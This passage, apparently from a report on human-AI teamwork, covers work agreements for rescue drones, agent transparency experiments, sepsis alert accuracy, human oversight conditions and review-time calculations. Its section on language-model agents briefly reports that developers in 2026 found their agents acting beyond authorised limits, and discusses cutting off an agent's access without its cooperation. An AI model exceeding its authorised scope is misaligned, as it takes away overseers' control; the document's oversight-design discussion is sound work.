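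Disaster specialists who tried HAC-ER disliked its dependence on mobile phone coverage. They suggested that drones should coordinate directly with nearby responders instead of sending everything through headquarters. If the person with authority has a bad connection to the crew, they may be unable to approve each step. The crew then needs rules for acting without approval before it sets out.

### Team design patterns and work agreements

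Much of the work on writing such rules comes from TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, and Delft University of Technology. Their team design patterns are modelled on the work of Christopher Alexander, who catalogued recurring problems in architecture together with solutions that had worked. A pattern for a human-agent team has a name, a description, a diagram of who does what, an example, its requirements, and its good and bad consequences. Listing the consequences is useful because it makes the designer write down the arrangement's drawbacks.

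*Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* (Leijnse, 2021) applies the method to a firefighter repairing a chemical leak while an agent monitors the weather. If the wind turns, toxic gas may reach the firefighter. If the firefighter also knows that a child is in the area, whether to leave is a moral decision as well as a practical one. For such cases, Leijnse uses a taxonomy by van der Waa and colleagues, which sets out the minimum that a pattern must specify about the roles of both people and agent in a morally sensitive decision. Research on machine ethics has focused mostly on building moral rules into machines, and less on what the people working with them need.

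Within a pattern, a person and an agent settle the details through *work agreements*, which are explicit rules about who does what, who tells whom, and when. Each agreement names the member who owes the action and the member to whom they owe it, and it can oblige, permit or forbid something. In Leijnse's scenario, the crew agrees at the start of the incident whom the agent should notify of a danger, what form the warning should take and whether a robot should take over the task.

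Eleven specialists from TNO and 13 professional firefighters contributed to the study, which also included a computer simulation. Leijnse concluded that warnings tailored by work agreements would probably improve team performance. This conclusion is a judgement about a design and provides little evidence of how a crew would perform with it at a real leak.

The following invented agreement for Ana and Ben's search covers what happens when a floor becomes unsafe while Ben is working on it.

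| Part | What the crew agrees |
|---|---|
| **Parties** | The drone and the planning agent owe this to Ana, who leads the crew. |
| **Trigger** | Ana closes a floor, or three images in a row from the drone show a crack widening there. |
| **Duties** | Ben leaves by the marked route. The agent takes his remaining rooms off his list. The drone first checks his way out, and may then look into those rooms without asking. It must record them as "looked into", never as "searched". |
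| **Notification** | Ana and Ben get the same alarm at the same moment, by sound and vibration. Ana also receives the latest image and the list of unfinished rooms. If Ben does not reply within 15 seconds, the alarm repeats and Ana calls him by radio. |
| **Cancellation** | Only Ana can reopen the floor. The drone confirms her order, finishes the room it is in and returns the others to Ben's list. The agreement also ends if she orders everyone out. If the drone loses contact with her for a minute, its permission lapses and it flies back to the stairwell. |

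The cancellation clause is the one that a crew would most easily forget. Without it, the drone might still be searching Ben's rooms after he had gone back in, and its noise would drown out anyone calling for help. The crew should also check the agreement against its other rules. They have already told the drone to land whenever the rescuers need to listen, so they must decide whether that still applies during an alarm. (It probably should not, because Ben may need the drone's pictures to get out.)

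### Plays and planning guidelines

A work agreement governs one situation, whereas a *play* coordinates the whole team. Miller and colleagues took the idea from the playbooks of sports teams. The leader calls a prepared routine by name, and every member, including the agent, starts on a known part of it, so one word replaces several orders. In the building search, "aftershock" might mean that the rescuers go to the nearest stairwell, the drone films the exits and the agent lists who has replied. The team may start the wrong play or continue one after the situation has changed, so each play also needs a word that stops it.

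Neerincx and colleagues include plays and work agreements in six guidelines for planning teamwork under time pressure:

1. *Anticipation*: forecast events, workload and shortages, and share the forecasts early.
2. *Adaptive task allocation*: decide beforehand how the agent's autonomy may change with urgency and workload.
3. *Prepared routines*: give the team plays, rules of thumb and checklists, and rehearse them.
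4. *Adaptability of informing and performing*: adjust how much information people receive, and how the team carries out its tasks, to the time they have.
5. *Trust calibration*: build explanations and prompts to question the agent into the normal work.
6. *Continuous monitoring*: follow the team's performance, cooperation and health, and use the results to revise the plan.

Neerincx and colleagues based the guidelines on the literature and two expert workshops, the second with 21 international specialists, but did not test them in a trial. The guidelines are sensible topics for a planning meeting, but they do not settle the hard choices. For instance, prepared routines work because everyone knows what will happen next, while adaptive allocation keeps changing it. A team could reconcile the two by rehearsing two or three fixed settings for the agent's autonomy and switching between them by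 name, instead of letting the level of autonomy vary freely.

### The handover itself

Control may pass from the agent to a person because the agent has reached its limits or because the person wants to step in. Neerincx and colleagues point out that meaningful human control depends on who makes the decision and on how much time people have to judge the situation. Designers should therefore work out how much warning people need for each job.

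Suppose smoke is blinding the drone and it has to hand control to Ben. He might need 5 seconds to notice the alert, 20 to put down his tools and pick up the controller, 15 to work out where the drone is and 10 to choose a direction, which is 50 seconds in total. If the drone can hover safely for only 30 seconds, he cannot take over in time, even if the chain of command puts him in charge. The designer can make the drone warn him earlier, give the controller to someone with free hands, or have the drone land by itself. These timings are invented, so a real team should measure its own in a rehearsal with noise, gloves and other work to do, and plan for the slow attempts rather than the average one.

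The message at handover has to be short enough to read in those few seconds. It should tell the person:

- what the agent was doing and what it was about to do next;
- what has gone wrong, or what it can no longer judge;
- how long the person has, and what the agent will do if nobody answers;
- which information is old or doubtful;
- who else knows.

A human-agent team needs a rule for what happens when a person doesn't reply. In the AtomicOrchid trial with headquarters in the loop, responders left eight of 39 assignments without a full reply, although answering took one tap. Some may have been running and others may have had no signal, and headquarters could not tell which. If an agent treats silence as consent to a handover, it will sometimes give up control when nobody has taken it. It is safer for the agent to keep control, in the least harmful state it can reach, until the person confirms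 the handover.

Everybody else must be able to see who has control. In HAC-ER, a commander could flag a drone that needed attention by making its tab flash on an operator's tablet. Once the operator took over, the commander's screen marked that drone as "tele-operated". Without this label, the commander might have kept sending the drone to new places while the operator was steering it somewhere else.

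A person may also need to reopen a decision that seemed finished, but whoever approves an order has little reason to look at it again without a prompt. HAC-ER recorded which reports each plan depended on. If somebody later corrected one of those reports, say because a "damaged building" was really a water source, the system alerted the commander who had approved the plan, within a minute in tests.

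Handing control back to the agent can also go wrong. The agent has to learn what the person did while in control, including anything done by voice or by hand that no sensor recorded. Otherwise it may undo the person's work, much as the AtomicOrchid agent tried to redirect a pair who had already set off.

### Setting limits for language-model agents

The AtomicOrchid agent could only match people with targets. An agent built on a language model may be able to read a headquarters' files, write to other agencies and run software, so its authority needs to be described much more fully. In 2026, AI developers reported cases of their own agents acting beyond what the developers had authorised.

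The headquarters could set out the agent's scope in a work agreement. Under it, the agent may read crew reports and draft orders, but it must ask before sending anything outside the headquarters. It must not change anyone's access rights, start other agents or contact the public. If it finds a way to reach its goal that the agreement does not mention, it must stop and ask.

Written limits are not enough for an agent that can misread them or plan around them. System administrators should therefore withhold the passwords and connections the agent does not need. They should also be able to cut off its access without its cooperation.

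An agent's permission to act should expire at the end of the shift, so that the incoming officer has to read it before renewing it. If the limits on what the agent may do without asking are too tight, it will interrupt the staff so often during the night that someone will give it permission for everything before morning.

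## Designing what the agent tells the team, and when

A work agreement can oblige an agent to notify somebody, but the designer still has to make four choices: what the agent shows of its goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty; whether it volunteers this or waits to be asked; when it may interrupt; and who receives the message. Most of the experiments below tested what to show one person on a screen. For the other three choices, designers rely more on judgement and on what hospitals have learned from their alarms.

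### Three levels of transparency

The usual guide to content is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* for the US Army Research Laboratory. Its three levels match the three parts of situation awareness. In the invented building search, the planning agent's messages to Ana might look like this:

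| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Goals and actions** | Its current state, its goal and what it proposes to do | "Search room 2.14 next, by the east stairs." |
| **2. Reasoning** | Its reasons, and the constraints it took into account | "Two missing people sat there. Rubble blocks the west stairs." |
| **3. Predictions** | The expected result, the chance of success and any uncertainty | "About six minutes. The floor plans are from 2009 and may be wrong." |

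A person must perceive and understand a situation before they can project what will happen next, but an agent doesn't always have to show information for all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Bhaskara (2017) pointed out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that nobody had tested this.

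Chen and colleagues want transparency to help people accept an agent's good recommendations and reject its bad ones. They do not expect it to increase trust, because someone who learns that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model so that information flows both ways. If the agent shows the three constraints behind its plan, a person who knows that one no longer matters can tell the agent to drop it. The agent can also show the information it has about the people. If the drone's display places Ben on the second floor after he has left, he can correct the error before the agent uses the wrong location in its plan.

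### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

The best-known test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different amount of information on the screen in each block. In three of the eight missions in each block, Plan A was wrong because the agent lacked information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

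Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their improvement over the plan alone. The plan-only rate in the first row is calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| What the agent showed | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan only** | about 76% | about 55% |
| **The plan and its reasoning** | 87% | 67% |
| **The plan, its reasoning and its uncertainty** | 89% | 81% |

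A participant who accepted Plan A every time would have been right in 62.5 per cent of missions. Participants were right in only about 68 per cent when the screen showed just the plan, and in about 86 per cent with the fullest display. Nearly all the improvement in accepting good plans came from showing the agent's reasoning, while the uncertainty information mainly helped people reject bad ones. Neither workload nor response time increased.

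These gains are large, but the task favoured explanations. Participants who rejected Plan A had only Plan B left to choose. The supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, and participants had received the information the agent had missed, so they could find the mistake by comparing the agent's reasons with their own messages. If an agent misreads a scan and bases its explanation on the misreading, its user can't check the explanation this way.

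### What later studies found

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated predictions from uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that performance was again best with the fullest display and that workload did not rise, but this time people took significantly longer to respond. A battle staff planning tomorrow's flights could accept the delay, but an air defence crew may not be able to.

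The same paper describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. People understood the robot's reasoning and foresaw its actions better when it displayed predictions as well as reasons. Displaying uncertainty too brought no further benefit. Information about uncertainty therefore helped people choose between plans but not keep track of a robot, perhaps because only those choosing between plans had to decide whether to overrule the agent.

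Bhaskara reviewed five such studies and concluded that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding further information did not reliably do so. Results for trust and usability were inconsistent. Rajabiyazdi later combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. In a more recent experiment, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), however, higher transparency improved how accurately people used an automated aid, as well as their decision time, workload and trust. Feedback meant to correct their trust did not make them more accurate.

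These studies are hard to average sensibly because "high transparency" meant showing predictions in one, uncertainty in another and the age of a report in a third. A designer can conclude from them that showing reasons is a good default, and that each further item needs its own test with the people who will use it.

### Explanations that make people more credulous

Telling people how old a report was caused problems in an experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara and the 2018 paper both describe. Participants guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. The agent gave either no reason, a short reason such as dense fog ahead, or the same reason with the time since the report came in.

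The short reason made people less likely to accept bad recommendations. When the agent added the age of the information ("1 hour"), people became about as complacent as they had been with no explanation, while reporting more trust in the agent. The number was correct but ambiguous, since an hour-old fog report could mean that the fog had cleared or thickened. A better message would have stated the implication, for instance that the fog might have lifted and somebody should check.

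In a second experiment, participants could see information about both routes themselves. RoboLeader's reasons no longer helped much, and people who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse with them. If a team can already see the facts on a map, a written explanation from the agent may do little more than make its advice seem authoritative.

Hospital clinicians can be misled in the same way. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and AI predictions. A deliberately biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the drop without highlights. Some highlights marked irrelevant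 features, but most clinicians did not use them to catch the AI's error.

An explanation is most useful if the reader can check it against something else. A nurse can check "Possible sepsis because lactate rose from 1.8 to 3.4 since noon" against the laboratory results, but "Possible sepsis based on the overall clinical picture" gives the nurse nothing specific to check.

### Speaking up, interrupting and choosing the listener

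An agent that waits for questions relies on people knowing what to ask. The synthetic member of the drone crew described earlier caused delays by waiting in this way. But if an agent volunteers everything it knows, people will soon stop reading. A workable rule is to volunteer a fact when it could change what somebody is about to do and that person probably doesn't know it. For example, Ana needs to hear about a new crack in the floor above her, but the drone's normal battery level can stay on the screen.

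An interruption needs a stricter test. The designer can ask how much harm a delay would do, what the recipient would have to stop doing, and how soon they will look at the screen anyway. A blocked exit justifies an alarm in Ben's ear, but a revised search order can wait until he finishes the room. The designer can also plan how to handle delayed messages, because several old notices arriving at once would interrupt him too.

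Software could try to judge when people are free to listen. In *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration*, Kadem and Al-Khazraji (2025) propose hospital agents that adapt to physiological signs of mental load and disengage if the clinician is paying too little attention. They suggest trying such agents in simulated hospitals first, which seems wise because a safety feature that withdraws help from an exhausted doctor could easily do harm.

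The National Academies committee defines team situation awareness as every member having the awareness their own responsibilities require, so it isn't enough for someone else in the headquarters to know. The committee recommends fitting displays to each role, with filters that let one member briefly see what another is looking at and what it means for that person's work. A storm, for example, affects aircraft routes for the air officer and supply trucks for the army officer. If both receive the same weather bulletin, each has to work out the consequences alone, and neither learns what the other has concluded.

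### Sepsis alerts and their arithmetic

Hospitals face all these choices with sepsis warnings. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save the patient, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse or confusion, have many other causes. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculates a sepsis score from the patient's record, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

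Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used data from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (about 6.6 per cent) involved sepsis. One measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, which would be 0.5 if it scored patients at random. Wong and colleagues found a value of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

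At an alert threshold of 6, the model's *sensitivity* was 33 per cent, meaning that it flagged a third of the stays with sepsis. Its *specificity* was 83 per cent, so it also flagged 17 per cent of the stays without sepsis. The number of alerts for each true case follows from these figures and the *prevalence*, which is the share of stays with sepsis:

alerts per true case = (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity)

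With the Michigan figures, this is (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.17) ÷ (0.066 × 0.33), or about 8.3. A nurse who checked each flagged patient once would check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and two thirds of patients with sepsis would never trigger an alert.

Moving the threshold reduces either missed cases or false alarms but increases the other. The middle row below uses the measured sensitivity and specificity. The other rows are estimates that assume the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width.

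| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 10,000 stays | Sepsis cases missed | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower** | 60% | 60% | 4,132 | 264 | 10.4 |
| **6, as tested** | 33% | 83% | 1,806 | 442 | 8.3 |
| **Higher** | 13% | 95% | 553 | 574 | 6.4 |

Raising the threshold removes more than two thirds of the alerts, but a nurse would still check about six patients to find each true case, and the model would miss another 132 true cases. The model performs poorly at any threshold, whereas one with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity would raise only 2.8 alerts per true case on the same wards.

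The share of alerts that are false depends just as much on how common the condition is. On a ward where only 2 per cent of patients develop sepsis, the Epic model at the same threshold and accuracy would produce about 26 alerts for each case it correctly flagged. A hospital should do this calculation for each ward before switching the alerts on everywhere.

Even the figure of eight is optimistic, because it counts only one alert per stay. Wong and colleagues calculated that if staff rechecked patients every time the score was high, they would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours. Doctors were also already treating many of the patients who were correctly flagged. The alert flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics, which is about 38 flagged stays for each patient it might have helped.

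A later evaluation at Michigan supported the same conclusion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found an accuracy of 0.62 on the same measure when they counted scores up until patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model's warnings apparently reflected suspicions the doctors already had.

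The alerts did help in one emergency department, where Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of Epic's warning with 598 patients and sent the alert to pharmacists as well as doctors. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial suggests that a mediocre score can help if it reaches someone who can get the drug to the patient, though one department is limited evidence for a general rule. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so the Michigan results do not show how the newer version performs.

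### TREWS and the clinicians who used it

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University designed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) so that a doctor or other qualified clinician would open the alert, look at the data behind it and record whether they thought the patient had sepsis.

Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, followed the system's use in five hospitals over two years. TREWS flagged 82 per cent of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of all alerts, so they had not learned to ignore them. They confirmed 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated, or about one in 2.6. This ratio isn't directly comparable with Epic's one in eight, because it depends on clinicians' judgement at the time, whereas Wong and colleagues applied a fixed definition to the records.

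*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) compared deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

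That is a large difference, but the study was not randomised. It compared prompt responses with late or missing ones, in hospitals that all had TREWS. A clinician may respond late because the ward is overwhelmed or the case is confusing, and either could raise mortality by itself. Statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences. The result supports answering a good alert quickly, but it does not show how many patients would have died without the system. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded the company that sells TREWS, which is another reason to want an independent trial. Introducing the alerts ward by ward in random order would show the system's effect on mortality much more clearly.

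*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews in which clinicians described working in partnership with TREWS and did not see it as a substitute for their own judgement. Most had no deep understanding of machine learning. They came to trust the system because they had experience with it, experts endorsed it, it left the decision to them, and it fitted into their work. This is relevant to teams planning to spend a lot of time on better explanations. However, the interviews show what users valued, and people can value a system that isn't helping their patients.

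### Agents that converse

A sepsis alert has a fixed form, so a hospital can count and test it. An agent built on a language model can phrase the same warning in many ways and answer questions about it, even when it has no basis for an answer. Its explanation may also be wrong, a problem the participants in Mercado's experiment did not face.

Designers should give urgent messages a fixed format. The agent could put the requested action first, then one reason the reader can check, then any uncertainty and how it affects the decision. On a ward, the message might read: "Please reassess bed 12 now. Blood pressure has fallen to 88/50 since 14:00. The last lactate result is six hours old, so it may not reflect a recent change." The agent can discuss the case further if the nurse asks. It should link each factual statement to the record it came from and label its inferences.

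Private conversations with the agent can also leave two officers with different answers to slightly different questions, without either of them knowing. Anything that affects the shared plan should go to a log that the whole team can read.

The most directly relevant published advice is by Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*. They held a workshop with 15 experts, drew 481 design recommendations from 93 empirical papers, and reduced the material to 24 guidelines. Some address the agent, and others the people working with it, the team's designers or the organisation. Several concern communication:

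- The agent should tell people what it can and cannot do.
- Its messages should be straightforward and lead to action.
- It should provide its data sources, signs of uncertainty and a way to give feedback.
- It should make its work visible while it carries out a task, so that the team can follow.
- Its proactive behaviour should suit the way the team works.

The workshop experts wanted the agent to consult people when it was unsure, but one remarked that nobody wants an explanation for every click. Experts who later reviewed the draft worried that step-by-step explanations and lists of sources could lead to over-reliance. Yurrita and colleagues changed "provide explanations" to "provide information" in the guideline on checking output. The new wording is more cautious, but designers have to decide which information would expose a mistake.

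The guidelines have had only light testing so far. Ten further experts read about an imagined failure involving a coding, legal, travel or personal health assistant, and considered how the guidelines might have prevented it. The researchers discarded one person's answers because their quality dropped, possibly from fatigue. The other nine mostly found the guidelines clear, and relevant to the coding and legal cases. They had more doubts about the travel and health assistants, which served consumers rather than working teams. All 25 experts in the project were academics, and Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that real organisations still need to evaluate and adapt the guidelines.

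The guidelines also work only if a language model can follow them, for instance when a designer puts them in its standing instructions. A hospital can check this in a simulated shift by running the same cases with and without the guidelines, planting several wrong suggestions, and counting how many of these the staff accept and how many times the agent interrupts them.

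## Organising human oversight that can change the outcome

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines *human oversight* as supervision of a system by at least one person, usually with the authority to influence what the system does or reverse its effects. It describes reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. A reviewer who signs every proposal fits the definition but reduces no risk. Whoever designs or judges the team therefore has to find out whether human review changes the outcome when a proposal is bad.

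### The ironies of automation

The problem is older than AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in industrial plants, where operators had gone from controlling the process to watching a computer control it. Designers automated the work because they thought operators unreliable, yet left them every task that nobody knew how to automate, including checking the computer. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". The plant had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, who was therefore poorly placed to judge its work. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator also has no time to verify each decision and can only ask whether the result looks acceptable.

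Bainbridge also quantified the inattention that Fitts and colleagues had described. Citing vigilance studies, she wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also lose the skill to take over when they stop using it. A good control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

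Later experiments supported her on monitoring. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults. Participants missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They monitored the gauges well when that was their only task, but night nurses and duty officers nearly always have other work to do.

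Bainbridge proposed demanding remedies. If a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Her paper is a short argument about control rooms, not an experiment, but the last remedy applies easily to air defence.

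### Four conditions, each with a test

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* is knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which a person may lack after a sleepless night or hours of boredom. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

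An assessor could test the four conditions like this:

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal power** | During a realistic exercise, ask the overseer to stop or reverse one of the agent's actions, and time how long this takes to have an effect. | The action finishes first, or somebody else has to agree. |
| **Epistemic access** | Show the overseer past cases on the normal screen, some with wrong recommendations. Ask what is wrong and what to do about it. | The overseer accepts the wrong cases, or rejects right and wrong ones alike. |
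| **Self-control** | Plant errors early and late in simulated shifts, both quiet and busy. | The overseer catches far fewer late in the shift, or when other duties pile up. |
| **Fitting intentions** | Compare what an approval and an override each cost the overseer in forms, delay and blame. | Approving takes one click, and overriding takes a written report. |

The first test should use the real controls and chain of command. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. The last test matters because accountability can strengthen or weaken oversight. People who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention, but Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who must file a report after each override may let a bad output through. Oversight can also conflict with an overseer's other duties. A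 coordinator whose superiors judge them by how quickly crews leave has a reason not to stop a doubtful order.

Overseers' good intentions depend partly on their job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which combines co-design workshops with research on job design, concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions. It proposes making the work motivating and satisfying, so that overseers see their contribution as meaningful. That seems sensible, but a satisfied reviewer can still miss errors, so the assessor also needs the other tests.

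Planted errors also have limits. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Airport security faces the same problem when it inserts images of imaginary weapons into baggage scans, and it tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. A hospital could plant and disclose errors in the same way in simulation, where a missed error cannot reach a patient.

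According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. A hospital that makes a nurse answerable for an agent she cannot stop therefore assigns blame without creating any oversight. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because that depends on the setting, so the assessor has to choose a pass mark before the test. For a ventilator agent, the pass mark might be that the nurse catches nine out of ten dangerous settings in time to change them.

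### Meaningful human control

The four conditions concern the person doing the checking, while *meaningful human control* concerns the whole arrangement, including the people who designed, bought and configured the system. The term came from debates about autonomous weapons. Its best-known philosophical analysis is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which proposes two conditions.

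*Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a patient and her doctor have agreed to stop intensive treatment and keep her comfortable. If the ventilator agent keeps pursuing a blood oxygen target, it doesn't track that reason, even if a nurse is present. An assessor can test for tracking by changing one morally important fact in a simulation and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

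*Tracing* requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understood both what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for it. The assessor can check this by taking an actual decision and looking for that person. The vendor's engineer may have understood the software but known nothing about the ward. The nurse knew the patient but had no training in how the agent behaves. The manager who signed the contract knew neither. All three did part of the work, but the ventilator fails the test because nobody had both kinds of understanding.

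On this analysis, having a person approve every action is neither enough nor always necessary. An airbag can satisfy both conditions even though no one approves its release. The analysis leaves open the hard question of whose reasons a system should track when they conflict. The commander may want speed, the lawyer may want a second source, and the pilot may want to get home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged such reasons by how closely they connect to the system's behaviour, which helps an analyst list them but doesn't determine whose should take priority.

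Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the idea usable by engineers in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022). They ask for four properties:

- an explicit account of the situations in which the system may morally operate;
- compatible representations of the task in the people and the machine;
- responsibility that matches each person's ability and authority to control the system;
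- explicit links between the machine's actions and people who know they are responsible.

An assessor can check the first and last of these properties in documents and logs. The second requires methods for measuring shared mental models, and the third requires the assessor to judge what counts as a match. The list is useful for inspections, but it doesn't give a buyer a score for comparing two systems.

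### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, doubts that such requirements protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that there is little evidence people can do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of a human check legitimises flawed algorithms, because it lets an agency adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject. If the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can then blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

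For example, a hospital might consider buying a triage agent that ranks too many elderly patients as low priority. The purchasing committee would probably refuse to let it act alone, but might accept it on learning that a nurse always makes the final decision. If the nurse has 40 seconds per patient and follows the ranking, the oversight rule has made the committee more willing to approve the agent without protecting patients from its errors.

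Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since people have caught automated errors in several studies. At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, for example, a technical fault made a tool display some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Training can help, for instance by exposing people to the system's errors before they use it on real cases, although Green considers the benefits of such measures inconsistent.

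These replies show that oversight can work, but not that it will work in the next hospital to buy an agent. Green's proposal addresses this gap by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. Removing the human check while keeping the algorithm would leave a flawed tool running with nobody able to stop it, so his paper should not be read as a reason to do that.

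### Working out the review time

Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Often the simplest reason is that the reviewers don't have the time. The number of reviewers a team needs is:

reviewers = items per hour × minutes per proper check ÷ minutes each reviewer can spend checking per hour

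The designer should measure how long a proper check takes by timing experienced staff as they look for planted errors. Timing current practice would only record existing habits, good or bad. The figures below are invented.

| Work to check | Items per hour | Minutes per proper check | Checking minutes per reviewer per hour | Reviewers needed | Time per item with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
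| **Crew movements in a flood headquarters** | 40 | 4 | 45 | 4 | 68 seconds |
| **Agent's warnings on a ward** | 3 | 10 | 15 | 2 | 5 minutes |
| **Proposed targets for an air battle staff** | 10 | 60 | 45 | 14 | 4.5 minutes |

The formula gives a minimum, because items don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue with one reviewer, the average wait before a check starts is:

wait = minutes per check × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

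If each check takes four minutes, crews wait 4 minutes when checking occupies half the reviewer's time, 16 minutes at 80 per cent and 36 minutes at 90 per cent. A headquarters that staffs for the average hour will therefore have a long queue whenever the flood gets worse. Reviewers can then let the crews wait or check less carefully, and less careful checking is much harder to notice.

If there are more outputs than reviewers can check, the designer can add reviewers, slow the agent down or choose which outputs people see. Sterz and colleagues describe one way to choose. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. For some tasks, restricting people to the set improved the joint accuracy of people and software. But the probability is an average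 over cases like those used to set up the method, so it guarantees nothing about an unusual patient. An enemy may also find a way to make the software produce wrong answers with high confidence.

Some safeguards make checking slower. For instance, seeing the agent's answer first can anchor reviewers, drawing their attention to the evidence that supports it. Making them record their own judgement beforehand should reduce this effect, but each case may then take almost as long as it would without the agent. The hospital would lose much of the speed it wanted from the agent, but the better check may well justify that when a mistake could mean a lethal dose.

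### The Lavender reports

The best-known dispute about review time concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that, early in the war, officers treated its output almost as an order. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. According to the investigation, an internal check of a sample had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

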